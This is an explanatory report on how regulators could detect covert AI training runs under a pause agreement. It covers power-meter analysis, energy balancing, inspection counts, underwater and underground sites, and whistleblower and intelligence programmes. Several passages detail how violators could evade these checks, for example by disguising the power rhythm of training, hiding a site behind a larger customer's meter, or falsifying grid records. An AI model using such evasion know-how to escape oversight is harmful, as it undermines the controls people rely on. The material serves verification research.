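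The simulations led MIRI, where Rahman works, to change its draft. The original limit counted only computing speed, so an unregistered site could have 50 older A100 chips, which together have more than three times the memory of 16 H100s. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the new version also requires registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. A violator would then need about five times as many sites. MIRI's post says the change nearly doubles the violator's cost, while Rahman's later paper estimates an increase of roughly 50 percent for a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

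Rahman writes that sites below the registration limit would be "undetectable by thermal and electrical means". Watching internet traffic would not help much either, because a site needs less than 40 megabits per second and can encrypt and disguise what it sends. Rahman instead recommends chip registers, whistleblower programs, the memory limit and inspections at short notice, but rates none of them highly effective against a state.

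### A small site with its own electricity meter

Parshall used a modified version of Rahman's simulator and reached a different conclusion about electricity. A site with 16 H100s draws about 26 kW at the meter, which is little for a data center but a lot for most other customers. In a house, it would need at least half the capacity of the transformer that supplies the home, and probably a second air conditioner running year-round. Parshall therefore considers homes very unlikely locations and looks at businesses.

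According to a 2018 federal survey, about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kW on average. In the other 84 percent, a 16-chip site with its own meter would stand out by its total use alone.

The remaining buildings differ from a computing site mainly in when they use power. Engineers measure this with the load factor, which is average load divided by peak load. An office that averages 60 kW and peaks at 120 kW has a load factor of 0.5, which is typical for a business that closes at night. A site that trains a model around the clock has a load factor close to 1. If its operators ran it only half the time to imitate an office, they would need twice as many chips, and therefore twice as many sites, to do the same work.

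Parshall checked how many ordinary buildings have such a constant load. Among 796 metered buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share held for all 943,000 buildings, inspectors would have about 7,000 to check. This estimate is rough because the sample is mostly university and public buildings and leaves out those between 25 and 50 kW, the range where a 16-chip site would fall. A computer model of the national building stock contains almost no buildings with such a constant load, but Parshall thinks it overstates how much demand varies.

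The data for this check largely exist. About 85 percent of commercial meters in the United States are smart meters, which can record use every 15 minutes or every hour. The 26 kW drawn by a 16-chip site is only about 0.1 percent of the load on a 115-kilovolt transmission line, but a utility can notice it in an individual customer's records.

### Energy balancing between levels of the grid

A site could bypass its own meter by illegally tapping the power line. Utilities look for this theft with energy balancing, which uses the fact that the power entering part of the grid must equal the power leaving it.

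High-voltage lines carry electricity from power plants to substations. From there, feeder lines distribute it to local transformers and customers. The United States has about 200,000 feeder lines, each carrying roughly 6,000 kW. Suppose a meter at the start of a feeder shows 6,000 kW, the customers' meters add up to 5,800 kW, and the wires and transformers should lose about 170 kW as heat. The remaining power, about 30 kW, is going somewhere the utility does not know about.

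Nobody knows the losses exactly, and a 15 percent error in the 170 kW estimate would be as large as the load of a 16-chip site. Looking for a sudden change in the unexplained power is easier, because a constant error in the estimated losses does not affect it.

Parshall tried this with recordings from the California Institute of Technology's campus network. The unexplained power typically fluctuated by 4 to 5 kW, so a 26 kW site switching on would cause a jump five to seven times the normal variation. But about once a day, ordinary equipment caused a jump of 19 to 24 kW, nearly as large as the site's. A site that was already running when monitoring began would cause no sudden change until it stopped or restarted.

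The campus was also an easy case because it had about a dozen meters that took a reading every second. A utility feeder may have more than a thousand customers, with readings every 15 minutes or hour. Parshall found no published measurement of the smallest hidden load that balancing can detect on a real feeder.

Energy balancing finds only power that no customer's meter records. If a site pays for its electricity, the same use is measured at the start of the feeder and on a customer's meter, so balancing shows no gap. Utilities therefore also need to check customers' load factors, but a site behind a larger customer's meter could escape both methods.

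### Cannabis farms and cryptocurrency mines

Utilities have searched for hidden loads of about this size for years. The best-documented case is in British Columbia, Canada, where indoor cannabis growers stole electricity from the public utility, BC Hydro. The utility estimated the theft at 500 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year in 2006 and 850 GWh a few years later, worth about 105 million Canadian dollars.

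Parshall estimates from police records that the lights at a typical farm drew 20 to 32 kW, which would mean 3,000 to 4,800 farms were stealing power. Fans and cooling could have doubled or tripled each farm's use, which would mean there were fewer farms. BC Hydro recorded only 430 to 594 cases of theft a year in the years before smart meters, perhaps a tenth of the total.

The utility then installed smart meters and analyzed their readings for signs of theft. It also built an energy-balancing system with 9,116 measurement points, about six for each main feeder. BC Hydro says theft fell by more than 80 percent. The smart meters probably caused most of the drop, because theft had been declining since 2012 and balancing across feeders began only around 2015. Some growers may also have started paying for their electricity, which would count as a reduction in theft even though their farms kept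 operating.

Cutting electricity theft by 80 percent from 850 GWh a year still leaves 170 GWh a year. That is an average of 19 MW, enough to power about 750 sites with 16 chips each.

Other searches found many hidden loads and missed many too:

- **Sacramento, California.** The municipal utility gave police lists of customers with high electricity use. According to court filings, by 2023 its threshold was an average of about 3.8 kW, a seventh of what a 16-chip site would draw.
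- **Dagestan, Russia.** Engineers cut the internet in two villages without warning, and demand fell by 3.2 MW as about 900 cryptocurrency mining machines stopped. The same test might miss a training site, which can work for a while without a connection.
- **Iran.** Authorities seized 240,000 mining machines in three years, which had used about 800 MW. An official estimated that another 700,000 were still running.
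- **China.** The government restricted cryptocurrency mining in 2021, and the country's recorded share of bitcoin mining fell to almost nothing by August. In September it was back at 22 percent, which researchers at Cambridge took as a sign of significant underground mining.

These cases show that utilities can find loads as small as a 16-chip site when they have a reason to look. The cases are less useful for estimating how many training sites a search would miss, because most of the people caught were stealing power or running a business on a household tariff. A utility would have no financial reason to investigate a site that paid the normal commercial price, so a regulator would have to order the search.

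### Sites behind a larger customer's meter

A computing site is much harder to find inside a factory or hospital whose own demand hides the extra load. Parshall assumes that nobody would notice the site if it used less than a fifth of the host's electricity. To hide a 16-chip site, the host must then average at least 128 kW, and about 235,000 places in the United States use that much. Inspectors cannot tell from electricity data which of these places to visit, so Parshall calculates how many they would have to visit at random.

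Suppose *S* of *N* possible hosts contain a site, and inspectors visit *k* different hosts. Each site escapes with probability 1 − *k*/*N*, so all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − *k*/*N*)<sup>*S*</sup>. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, this must be 5 percent:

*k* = *N* × (1 − 0.05<sup>1/*S*</sup>)

Parshall's main example has 130 sites. With 235,000 possible hosts, *k* is about 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year if the inspectors have two years. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, makes about 30,000 visits a year.

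The 130 sites correspond to a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, 100 times the MIRI draft's limit. Smaller runs need fewer sites, so they are harder to find. The first row of this table applies Parshall's method to a run at the MIRI limit, and the other rows are Parshall's own results.

| Size of run | 16-chip sites | Visits a year if inspectors always recognize a site | Visits a year if they recognize it half the time |
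|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 2 | 91,000 | 260,000 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 534 |

Random visits would therefore work well against a very large run but poorly against one that only just broke the MIRI limit. To catch a violator with two sites, inspectors would need to make three times as many visits as OSHA does, even if they recognized every site they entered.

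The number of sites a violator needs also depends on what it can buy. Parshall's example is demanding for inspectors because it assumes connections of 1 gigabit per second, 740 days of uninterrupted training, and enough memory at each site for whatever model the violator prefers. If each site had only the 1,280 gigabytes of memory that the MIRI draft allows, the violator would need 298 sites, and inspectors would need fewer than 1,200 visits a year. With the slower connections in Rahman's simulation, the violator would need 4,706 sites, and about 150 visits over the two years would probably be enough.

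Other assumptions are more generous to the inspectors. Parshall tested a simple check that flags a customer whose monthly electricity use rises by at least 20 percent and stays high for six months. The check missed 17 to 26 percent of the hidden sites that should have been large enough to notice. The customers it failed to clear would roughly double the number of places to visit. If inspectors also failed to recognize half the hidden sites they visited, the example with 130 sites would take about 10,600 visits a year instead of 2,700. The check also needs records from before the chips were installed, so it would not work for a building that had contained them from the start.

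Inspectors could plausibly overlook some sites. In the 2018 survey, about 116,000 commercial buildings reported having a data center room, so finding servers in one would not be unusual. Inspectors would have to recognize the AI chips among them.

Finding one site might not expose the others. A 16-chip cluster is legal under the MIRI draft as long as it does not work with other clusters, and Rahman warns that a regulator might be unable to prove that it does. The newest distributed methods can continue when some sites drop out, so the violator could disconnect a site that inspectors had found and keep using the rest. Inspectors would have to preserve the hardware quickly and trace its purchase and network connections.

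A violator with larger sites would need fewer of them but would have fewer places to hide them. One site with 2,048 chips could complete the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in two years. It would draw 3.3 MW, and Parshall estimates that fewer than a thousand American sites are large enough to hide that load. Inspectors visiting 329 sites a year could check nearly all of them in two years.

### What a power meter shows about the work itself

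Total electricity use shows that something is running, but not what it is. Power use during training has a more distinctive pattern. It rises and falls with each training step, because the chips all calculate at once and then all exchange results at once.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for following this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. The method divides a power recording into short pieces, finds the strongest rhythms in each, and looks for one that changes only gradually from piece to piece. In simulations, it recognized at least 96 percent of five-minute recordings of training when the operator was not hiding anything, and wrongly flagged 1 percent of recordings without a large training run. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

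Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways to disguise the rhythm. The most successful hid 73 percent of the five-minute recordings, but the detection method still caught 87 percent of such runs within a day. In a small experiment, this disguise required 93 percent more computing to train an equally good model. They did not model an operator using batteries to smooth out the demand.

All the power recordings in that study are synthetic. The method looks for cycles lasting between 0.6 and 3.3 seconds, but in three real training jobs that Parshall analyzed, each step took between 10 and 16 seconds. Kimpson and colleagues say the method could be extended to slower cycles, but they have not tested this.

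Parshall combined those jobs with real recordings of the grid to test whether the rhythm could be detected outside the building. Power lines usually have three wires that share the load. If a 16-chip site used only one of them, a detector could almost always find its rhythm, even at the supply to a whole campus. If the site spread its load evenly over all three, as larger equipment often does, the rhythm mostly disappeared among other loads.

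A national search would also need far fewer false alarms than Parshall's detector, which was set to allow about one a day on each line. At that rate, 200,000 feeders would produce 6 million false alarms a month. Ordinary smart meters also could not supply the data, because they do not store second-by-second readings. For now, these methods are better suited to known data centers, or to a suspected building where inspectors have installed their own meter.

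Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that comparing a declared data center's total electricity use with its declared work puts only a weak limit on how much undeclared work it could be doing. On the Nvidia A100 chip they measured, one operation could take from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mainly on the number format. An owner can do the declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy saved for undeclared work.

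In Kimpson and colleagues' worst case, the declared work takes up 42 percent of the machine's capacity, and the meter readings cannot rule out that hidden work filled all the remaining time. The hidden work could use a faster number format, so it could amount to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared format. This is an upper bound, but they also constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times the machine's capacity without changing its total energy use. With strong additional checks, such as repeating the declared work under known conditions, the upper bound fell to 0.059.

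The same uncertainty could hide undeclared chips that share a declared data center's power supply. Parshall suggests comparing grid readings with those from meters inside the facility, though nobody has tested this yet. The comparison could reveal power going to a part of the site that inspectors had not seen.

### When the government controls the records

Parshall's analysis assumes that nobody has falsified the meter readings or the utility's records. That is reasonable when a government is looking for a domestic company that is breaking the rules, but much less so when foreign inspectors are looking for a government project, since the government could order a utility to change a customer's readings and adjust the feeder's totals to match.

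Inspectors could reduce their dependence on the utility by installing their own meters. Covering a country with as many feeders as the United States would take about 200,000 meters, and inspectors would still need unfalsified readings from the customers on each feeder. The host government might also refuse, since detailed electricity records show when factories and military bases are active.

Random visits would face a similar problem. Rahman notes that the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year under their last arms control treaty. Parshall's main example needs about 150 times as many visits, mostly to businesses that have nothing to do with AI. A government could also place its sites in military buildings and keep inspectors out, and random visits to businesses would then miss them.

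A site that generates its own power does not appear in grid data, and Parshall does not analyze this possibility. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so a state might be able to power even a large secret data center without the grid. Some industrial plants also generate much of their own electricity. Parshall estimates that about fifty American sites are large enough to hide 20,000 H100s, and about half of the power they use comes from their own generators. American plants must report their output every month, but inspectors could not assume that another country's reports were complete.

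The counts of buildings and possible hosts cover only the United States. Parshall gives no comparable count for China, where the mix of factories, offices and housing is different. Chinese utilities already use energy balancing. State Grid accepts monthly losses of up to 7 percent in the area served by one local transformer. If normal losses were 3 percent, a 16-chip site that stole its power would push the total above 7 percent only where the area's average demand was below about 650 kW. Because the Chinese government owns State Grid, foreign inspectors would be relying on records from the government they were checking.

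## Engineering studies of underwater and underground data centers

A state could try to hide a large cluster from satellite imagery by putting it on the seabed, underground or inside an ordinary industrial building. Only the seabed option has been studied publicly in detail. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could secretly train a frontier model on the seabed using the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. It concludes that this is possible, but that a state would more likely build underground or inside an industrial building.

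### Underwater data centers so far

An underwater data center consists of sealed steel capsules on the seabed, connected to the shore by power and data cables. Its main advantage is that seawater removes heat with little electricity. Cooling used 3 percent of the power in Microsoft's first test, Project Natick, compared with 25 to 40 percent in older air-cooled data centers on land.

| Project | Operation | Size | Power |
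|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Natick, first test (California) | August to December 2015 | About 24 servers | Very low |
| Microsoft Natick, second test (Scotland) | 2018 to 2020 | 864 servers | 240 kW |
| Highlander, Hainan (China) | Commercial modules added in 2023 and 2025 | About 800 servers | Unclear |
| Highlander, Shanghai (China) | Since May 2026 | 192 racks | 2.3 MW, with 24 MW planned |

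Many of these figures come from the companies and lack independent confirmation. Microsoft's second capsule contained no GPUs, and Highlander has not disclosed which processors it uses. The Shanghai site is only partly underwater.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need far more power than any of these projects. The chips alone would use about 70 MW, and servers and network equipment would raise the total to about 150 MW. With newer chips, the total could reach 200 MW, more than 800 times the power of Microsoft's second capsule. Teague and colleagues do not consider this an obstacle, because existing submarine cables carry gigawatts. They assume 2 MW per capsule, which is more than anyone has verifiably achieved underwater, so the cluster would need 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares.

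### Why repairs are the main obstacle

Fewer than 1 percent of the servers in Microsoft's second capsule failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft said the likely reasons were that the capsule contained dry nitrogen, which prevents corrosion, and that no staff were there to bump into equipment or pull out cables. But nobody could repair the servers that did fail, so they stayed off until Microsoft raised the capsule.

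That is acceptable for ordinary cloud computing, where other servers can take over. In a large training run, thousands of chips depend on each other at every step, so a single fault can stop them all. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to figures that Teague and colleagues cite. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour.

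After these interruptions, software can often restart a run on spare machines without waiting for a repair. But some faults need a technician, who might have to unplug and reconnect a network part or clean dust off a fiber-optic cable. There are many such connections, and one published design for only 8,192 GPUs has 292 network switches. Optical connections may be the least reliable part of a large cluster, and nitrogen would not make them fail less often.

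A state could install many spare chips and connections, or raise capsules for repair. The company Subsea Cloud claims it can retrieve a capsule in 4 to 16 hours, but nobody has demonstrated this at scale. Teague and colleagues expect severe delays in either case. They do not estimate how many spares the cluster would need or how much longer training would take, so it is unclear whether the delays would deter a determined government.

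### Heat and sound from a running cluster

Nearly all the electricity that a cluster uses ends up as heat in the water. Whether a satellite could notice depends on how much water passes over the capsules and mixes with the warmed water:

Warming = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of cluster × depth of mixing)

In a calm lake with a current of half a centimeter per second, a cluster 300 meters wide that gave off 150 MW would warm the water by about 0.7°C if the heat mixed through a depth of 35 meters. In summer, when only the top 10 meters mix, the warming could reach 2.4°C. Currents along most open coasts are much faster, so the warming there would be smaller than the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. Thermal images might therefore reveal a cluster in a lake or sheltered bay, but probably not one in the open sea.

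Researchers have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 km, but the plant has a capacity of about 5,900 MW and releases the water at the surface in one place. SatVu's newer satellites take sharper images but would not help much, because HotSat-2 lacks the pair of infrared channels that scientists use to correct for water vapor when measuring sea temperature.

The cluster would also make noise. Electrical transformers hum at twice the frequency of the grid, at 100 or 120 hertz. Teague and colleagues estimate the total at 127 to 147 decibels one meter away, compared with about 156 for an offshore wind turbine. They assume that the sound has weakened by 15 log<sub>10</sub> *r* decibels at a distance of *r* meters, and that a sensor can detect about 75 decibels. A source of 137 decibels, the middle of their range, could lose 62 decibels before the sensor missed it:

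*r* = 10<sup>62/15</sup> ≈ 14,000 meters

The full range of source levels gives distances of about 3 to 60 km. Teague and colleagues prefer a working figure of 5 to 20 km because sound fades faster in shallow water. Even this is very rough, because they put the uncertainty in their noise estimate at 15 decibels either way, which changes the distance in this formula by a factor of ten.

A sensor that close would probably have to be in the suspected state's territorial waters, which extend 22 km from the coast. The US Navy's network for detecting submarines can pick up faint sounds from hundreds of kilometers away, but it relies on a deep layer of the ocean that carries sound unusually far, and existing underwater data centers are in shallow coastal water.

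Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum as an underwater data center, so detecting the sound would not prove that one was there. To confirm it, inspectors could map the seabed with sonar from an underwater drone. The drone could cover 9 hectares in a few passes, but an alert state would probably notice it, so an agreement would have to permit such surveys. Teague and colleagues argue that a state that rejected them would attract suspicion. But a refusal would be weak evidence of cheating, since a navy could also object because the sensors might track its submarines.

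### Construction at sea

Satellites can observe the shipyards that build the capsules and the ships that install them, but not the capsules themselves once they are 30 meters below the surface. Between 14 and 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and Teague and colleagues assume that 20 to 30 shipyards worldwide could make the capsules. About 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables that a large cluster needs.

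Teague and colleagues consider surveillance of shipyards and cable ships the most effective way to detect an underwater cluster. Commercial ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, and if a ship turns off its transmitter, satellite radar can still detect it. Analysts already use this method to find sanctions violators and illegal fishing boats.

The cable ships are probably the better target for inspectors. A capsule for shallow water is much simpler than a submarine, and Teague and colleagues concede that ordinary factories might eventually mass-produce them. China also has an industry that openly installs underwater data centers, so a capsule leaving a Chinese shipyard would not be suspicious in itself, and inspectors would have to check where each one went.

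Surveillance would also miss cables that a state laid before monitoring began, or during what looked like normal commercial work. Repairs would give monitors another chance to detect the site, because ships would have to keep returning to the same place. A state could reduce these visits by installing more spare equipment, but it would then have to build and sink more capsules.

These results apply to one cluster of 100,000 H100e, and Teague and colleagues do not analyze a smaller one. A cluster of 5,000 H100s would need only about four capsules of the assumed size. It would give off much less heat and noise and require far less work at sea, so it could be harder to detect at every stage.

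### Why other hiding places are likelier

Technicians could repair an underground cluster in the usual way, which avoids the main obstacle to training underwater. An industrial building would be easier still, since trucks could deliver the equipment without attracting attention and little construction would be visible. Teague and colleagues concede that both kinds of site may be easier to detect than an underwater one once they are running, but they think the difficulty of hiding construction at sea outweighs this.

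The comparison is plausible, but it takes up only one paragraph of their paper and includes no calculations for either alternative. There is also little other open research on these likelier cases. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss underground sensing only briefly and do not estimate what size of facility it could detect. Only one of the eight proposals they compared, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, includes geophysical sensing, which uses signals such as vibrations in the ground. Most of the available evidence comes from military work on bunkers and tunnels.

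### Finding underground facilities

Intelligence agencies have searched for underground sites for decades. *Underground Facilities* (Richelson, 2012) reports that in 2001 American agencies suspected there were more than 10,000 fortified or buried sites worldwide. Their joint center for analyzing such sites grew from 20 people in 1997 to 240 in 2009.

States can excavate enough space for a large cluster. In 1966 China began building an underground plutonium plant that eventually covered 104,000 square meters, though it abandoned the project before completion. At the density that Koopmanschap and Barten use, 100,000 H100e would take up about a fifth of that area.

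Satellite images can show digging and entrances, and analysts can estimate how much rock the builders have removed. In the 1990s, American satellites detected Libya building an underground chemical weapons plant. The US Defense Department described the project publicly in April 1996, and by late June the work had reportedly stopped.

*Characterization of Underground Facilities* (Happer, Cornwall and colleagues, 1999) reviews other methods. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, wrote it for the Pentagon's research agency. The review does not discuss data centers, so the last column of the table describes how each method might apply to them.

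| Method | What it detects | Approximate range | Use against a data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Digging, removed rock, entrances | Aircraft or satellite | Same as for any new excavation |
| Satellite radar | Ground sinking above a shallow tunnel | Satellite | Same as for any new excavation |
| Power-line sensors | Electrical load and type of equipment | 100 m | Promising, because the load is large and constant |
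| Ground vibration sensors | Running machinery | Up to 1 km | Possible for fans and pumps |
| Magnetic sensors | Electrical machinery | 1 km | Uncertain |
| Gravity and seismic imaging | Size and shape of empty spaces | 100 m | Cannot show what is inside |

Construction is again easier to detect than operation. In one test, a laser aimed at the ground picked up vibrations from a 1 MW tunnel-boring machine about 50 meters below, but Happer and colleagues expected machinery in a finished facility to produce much weaker signals. Digging can also make the ground sink. Above a tunnel 4.25 meters wide and 13 meters deep in English clay, the surface had sunk 2.2 cm after 23 days and 8 cm after 504 days. Satellite radar should be able to measure such changes, though they would probably be much smaller above deep tunnels in solid rock. A state that put its chips in an existing mine might do little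 new digging that others could detect.

Even then, a large data center would need much more power and cooling than most bunkers. Cooling a 10 MW site with air that warms by 30°C would take about 280 cubic meters of air per second. Happer and colleagues calculated that an observer on the ground 3 km away, using a lens 6 cm wide, could see hot air from a vent shimmer. The shimmer would be very hard to see from above, because it is visible only against a distant background.

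Most of the methods work only at short range, so inspectors need to know roughly where to look. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise describe geophysical sensing as a way to confirm a suspected site rather than search for one. Even then, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that these methods may not distinguish data centers from other underground construction.

The search for North Korean tunnels under the border with South Korea shows how hard detection can be even with many people on the ground. Hundreds of people searched with drills, aerial photographs and seismic sensors. They found four tunnels between 1974 and 1990, but defectors indicated that North Korea had completed about a dozen by the 1970s. Happer and colleagues attribute the discoveries mainly to defectors, North Korean mistakes and luck. A large data center should be easier to notice once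 it is running because, unlike the tunnels, it needs megawatts of power.

### Data centers in industrial buildings

A data center inside an existing factory might show no signs of construction, and heavy electricity use would not be unusual there. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories all use large amounts of power around the clock. So do cryptocurrency mines. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 of them in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. The average mine could therefore power around 50,000 H100s, including their cooling.

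Inspectors could easily visit 137 mines, but the list of suspects would grow quickly if they also had to visit factories and smaller sites.

Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' records to narrow the search, because data centers need many specialized parts besides chips. A factory that bought such parts without an obvious need for them would be worth a visit. They also propose that inspectors compare data centers with their plans during construction, as nuclear inspectors do, to check for hidden rooms. This would help at declared data centers, but inspectors would have no reason to make the same check at a factory they did not suspect.

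## Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services

Satellite images and electricity data become less useful as a hidden site gets smaller, but the people who build and run the site still know it exists. Baker and colleagues propose three ways to learn from them. A whistleblower program lets people report a violation, interviews may lead them to reveal one by accident, and intelligence services can look for evidence without the suspected state's cooperation.

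### Who would know about a secret data center

The researchers and engineers who use the chips would know about the project, as would the officials who ordered it. Finance and procurement staff would see the bills. Suppliers would know what they delivered, and builders, technicians and guards would know the site. If the chips came from a declared data center, somebody would also have to remove them and perhaps break the locks on them.

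Baker and colleagues illustrated how many people large AI projects involve by counting the contributors whom developers credited for three older models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centers. But the companies weren't trying to keep their teams small. OpenAI listed only 85 people as core contributors to GPT-4, and a covert project might manage with a group closer to that size.

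Splitting a project among many small sites hides it better from satellites but involves more people. If two people at each of the 130 sites in Parshall's main example knew about the chips, the state would have to trust 260 people in addition to its researchers.

### How a whistleblower program would work

Encrypted messages do not protect someone whom the state is filming or whose computer it has compromised. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest regular visits in person:

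1. The state and the verifier agree on which employees are relevant and what they may discuss. They can describe a possible violation in general terms but may not hand over models, data or code.
2. The state regularly sends these employees to a nearby office that the verifier has secured. Everyone stays for the same length of time, so a long visit does not give a whistleblower away.
3. On a supervised computer, each employee reads the declarations that concern their own work. A representative of each side is in the room, but neither can see the screen. The verifier also takes a hash of the files to check that the state has made the same declarations elsewhere.
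4. The employee tells the verifier about anything that does not match.

The third step lets an employee expose a violation without knowing about it. A technician who installed 6,000 chips in a building might see that the declaration lists only 5,000.

The state may ask its employees afterwards whether the verifier pressed them for trade secrets. This protects companies, but it also gives the state a chance to intimidate people.

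Some suppliers have too many employees for the visits to include everyone. TSMC and Amazon's cloud division each have about 100,000, so the visits would mainly include those in the most relevant jobs. Other employees could use anonymous internet channels if nobody was watching them closely.

A state might leave people off the list or send impostors. The verifier could compare the names with publications and social media, test whether visitors know their supposed jobs, and check whether the number of employees is normal for the work. These checks are most useful at organizations the verifier already knows. A secret data center has no public staff list, so the visits might reach only people indirectly involved with it, such as suppliers or employees of a declared company who helped divert chips.

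Rewards could encourage people to come forward. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported the bank Merrill Lynch for misusing customers' money shared $83 million after a $415 million settlement. A breach of an AI agreement might not lead to a fine, so the parties would probably have to set money aside for rewards. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for reports that the verifier can confirm independently, to discourage false accusations.

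Money is little use to a whistleblower in prison, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes offering whistleblowers asylum. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) would extend it to their families. Asylum helps only people who can leave the country, and a state could ban everyone in a covert project from traveling.

Scher also wants leaders to declare publicly that joining a covert project is a serious offense, even under orders. He cites as precedent a 1973 directive in which CIA director James Schlesinger told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. A leader secretly running a covert project could still make such a declaration, but would risk some staff taking it seriously.

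### Interviews and lie detection

In interviews, the verifier questions people who may not want to report anything. It can ask several coworkers about the same work and compare their answers. The coworkers could agree on a false story beforehand, but they might struggle to tell it convincingly. Baker and colleagues propose limiting the questions to an agreed list, as in the whistleblower program, so that interviews are not used to collect commercial or military secrets.

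Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends holding interviews about AI in neutral places, with guarantees of safety. Scher suggests that the home country of the researcher being interviewed might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the interviewers. That would make honest answers harder to get, because a researcher whose government is listening has a strong reason to repeat the official story.

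A reliable lie detector would make interviews much more informative, but none exists. The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) require polygraph tests for all their staff, yet Scher notes that scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening.

Even a fairly accurate lie-detection test would produce mostly false alarms if few people were lying. Suppose the verifier tests 10,000 researchers, of whom 100 are lying to hide their work on a covert project. If the test catches 80 percent of liars and wrongly flags 15 percent of honest people, it flags 80 liars and 1,485 honest researchers. Only about one in 20 of the people it flags would be lying.

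Scher would still fund research on lie detection and use weak results as a reason to investigate further. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

### What intelligence services could add

An intelligence service can recruit informants, intercept communications or break into computers. Baker and colleagues would leave this work to national agencies, which have decades of experience, because an international body with permission to spy would create new risks for every member. Countries with weak services could rely on the rivalry between stronger ones, since the United States and China, if both joined an agreement, would each have an interest in catching violations by the other.

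A country that accuses another of violating an AI agreement might refuse to show other countries its best evidence, because that could expose an informant or reveal how it intercepts messages.

Scher distinguishes surveillance of known AI organizations from the search for unknown ones. For known organizations, agencies could look for payments that suggest secret hiring or chip rentals. They could also run sting operations, in which an agent poses as a buyer to find chip owners willing to supply a covert project. Such stings might catch brokers but would do little against a government that already owned its chips.

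To find an unknown project, an agency must first work out who might be running one. Scher expects this to be harder than past searches for secret weapons programs, because chips and data centers are the only inputs to an AI project with a noticeable physical presence, and AI research needs relatively few chips. He cites a study by Peter Barnett, which found that developers probably needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s for about half of the algorithmic advances used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

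AI may also change intelligence work. Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer, argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that human sources will become more important because AI will make technical surveillance cheap and fill the information environment with disinformation. He also expects that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will operate, which may make human sources harder to meet.

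The MIRI draft agreement would use human sources to find chips, and interviews and whistleblowers to help enforce its restrictions on AI research. Scher and colleagues also want the agreement to support independent verification by the United States and China, so neither has to rely on a joint body's conclusions.

### Keeping track of experts

A covert project needs skilled people, so a verifier could also watch where such people work. How many it would have to watch depends on who counts as an expert. Scher gives a range from thousands, if only technical staff at leading AI companies count, to tens of millions, if all software engineers do. He considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate.

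Under his proposals, organizations and researchers whose work is close to the banned kind would have to declare themselves. Inspectors could then monitor their work devices or station auditors in their offices, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. If that were not enough, researchers might have to work in secure rooms without personal devices. Inspectors could also check network activity and door records, as employers already do to find people who secretly have a second job.

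A government could hide its researchers from a verifier that tracks AI experts by giving them false jobs at real companies. Ordinary job changes would also make their departures hard to notice. If the verifier followed 30,000 experts and 10 percent changed jobs each year, 300 who joined a covert project would be hidden among about 3,000 others who had changed jobs.

A state would probably need hardware security researchers to break the security features on AI chips, and they might be easier to track than larger groups. Academics whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that there are 100 to 200 such researchers in the United States and at least 200 in Europe. The verifier could plausibly identify most of the leading ones and give them a way to report violations. People who do this work inside intelligence agencies would be much harder to identify.

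Scher warns that governments could misuse verification for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. This risk seems particularly serious for measures that monitor individuals.

### A simple model of exposure

Suppose *n* people know a secret, and each independently has a probability *p* of revealing it in a given year. The secret lasts the year only if all of them keep it, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of exposure is therefore:

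1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each person has a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the secret in a given year, the chance of exposure that year is 9.5 percent with 100 people and 63 percent with 1,000. Over five years, these figures rise to 39 percent and 99 percent.

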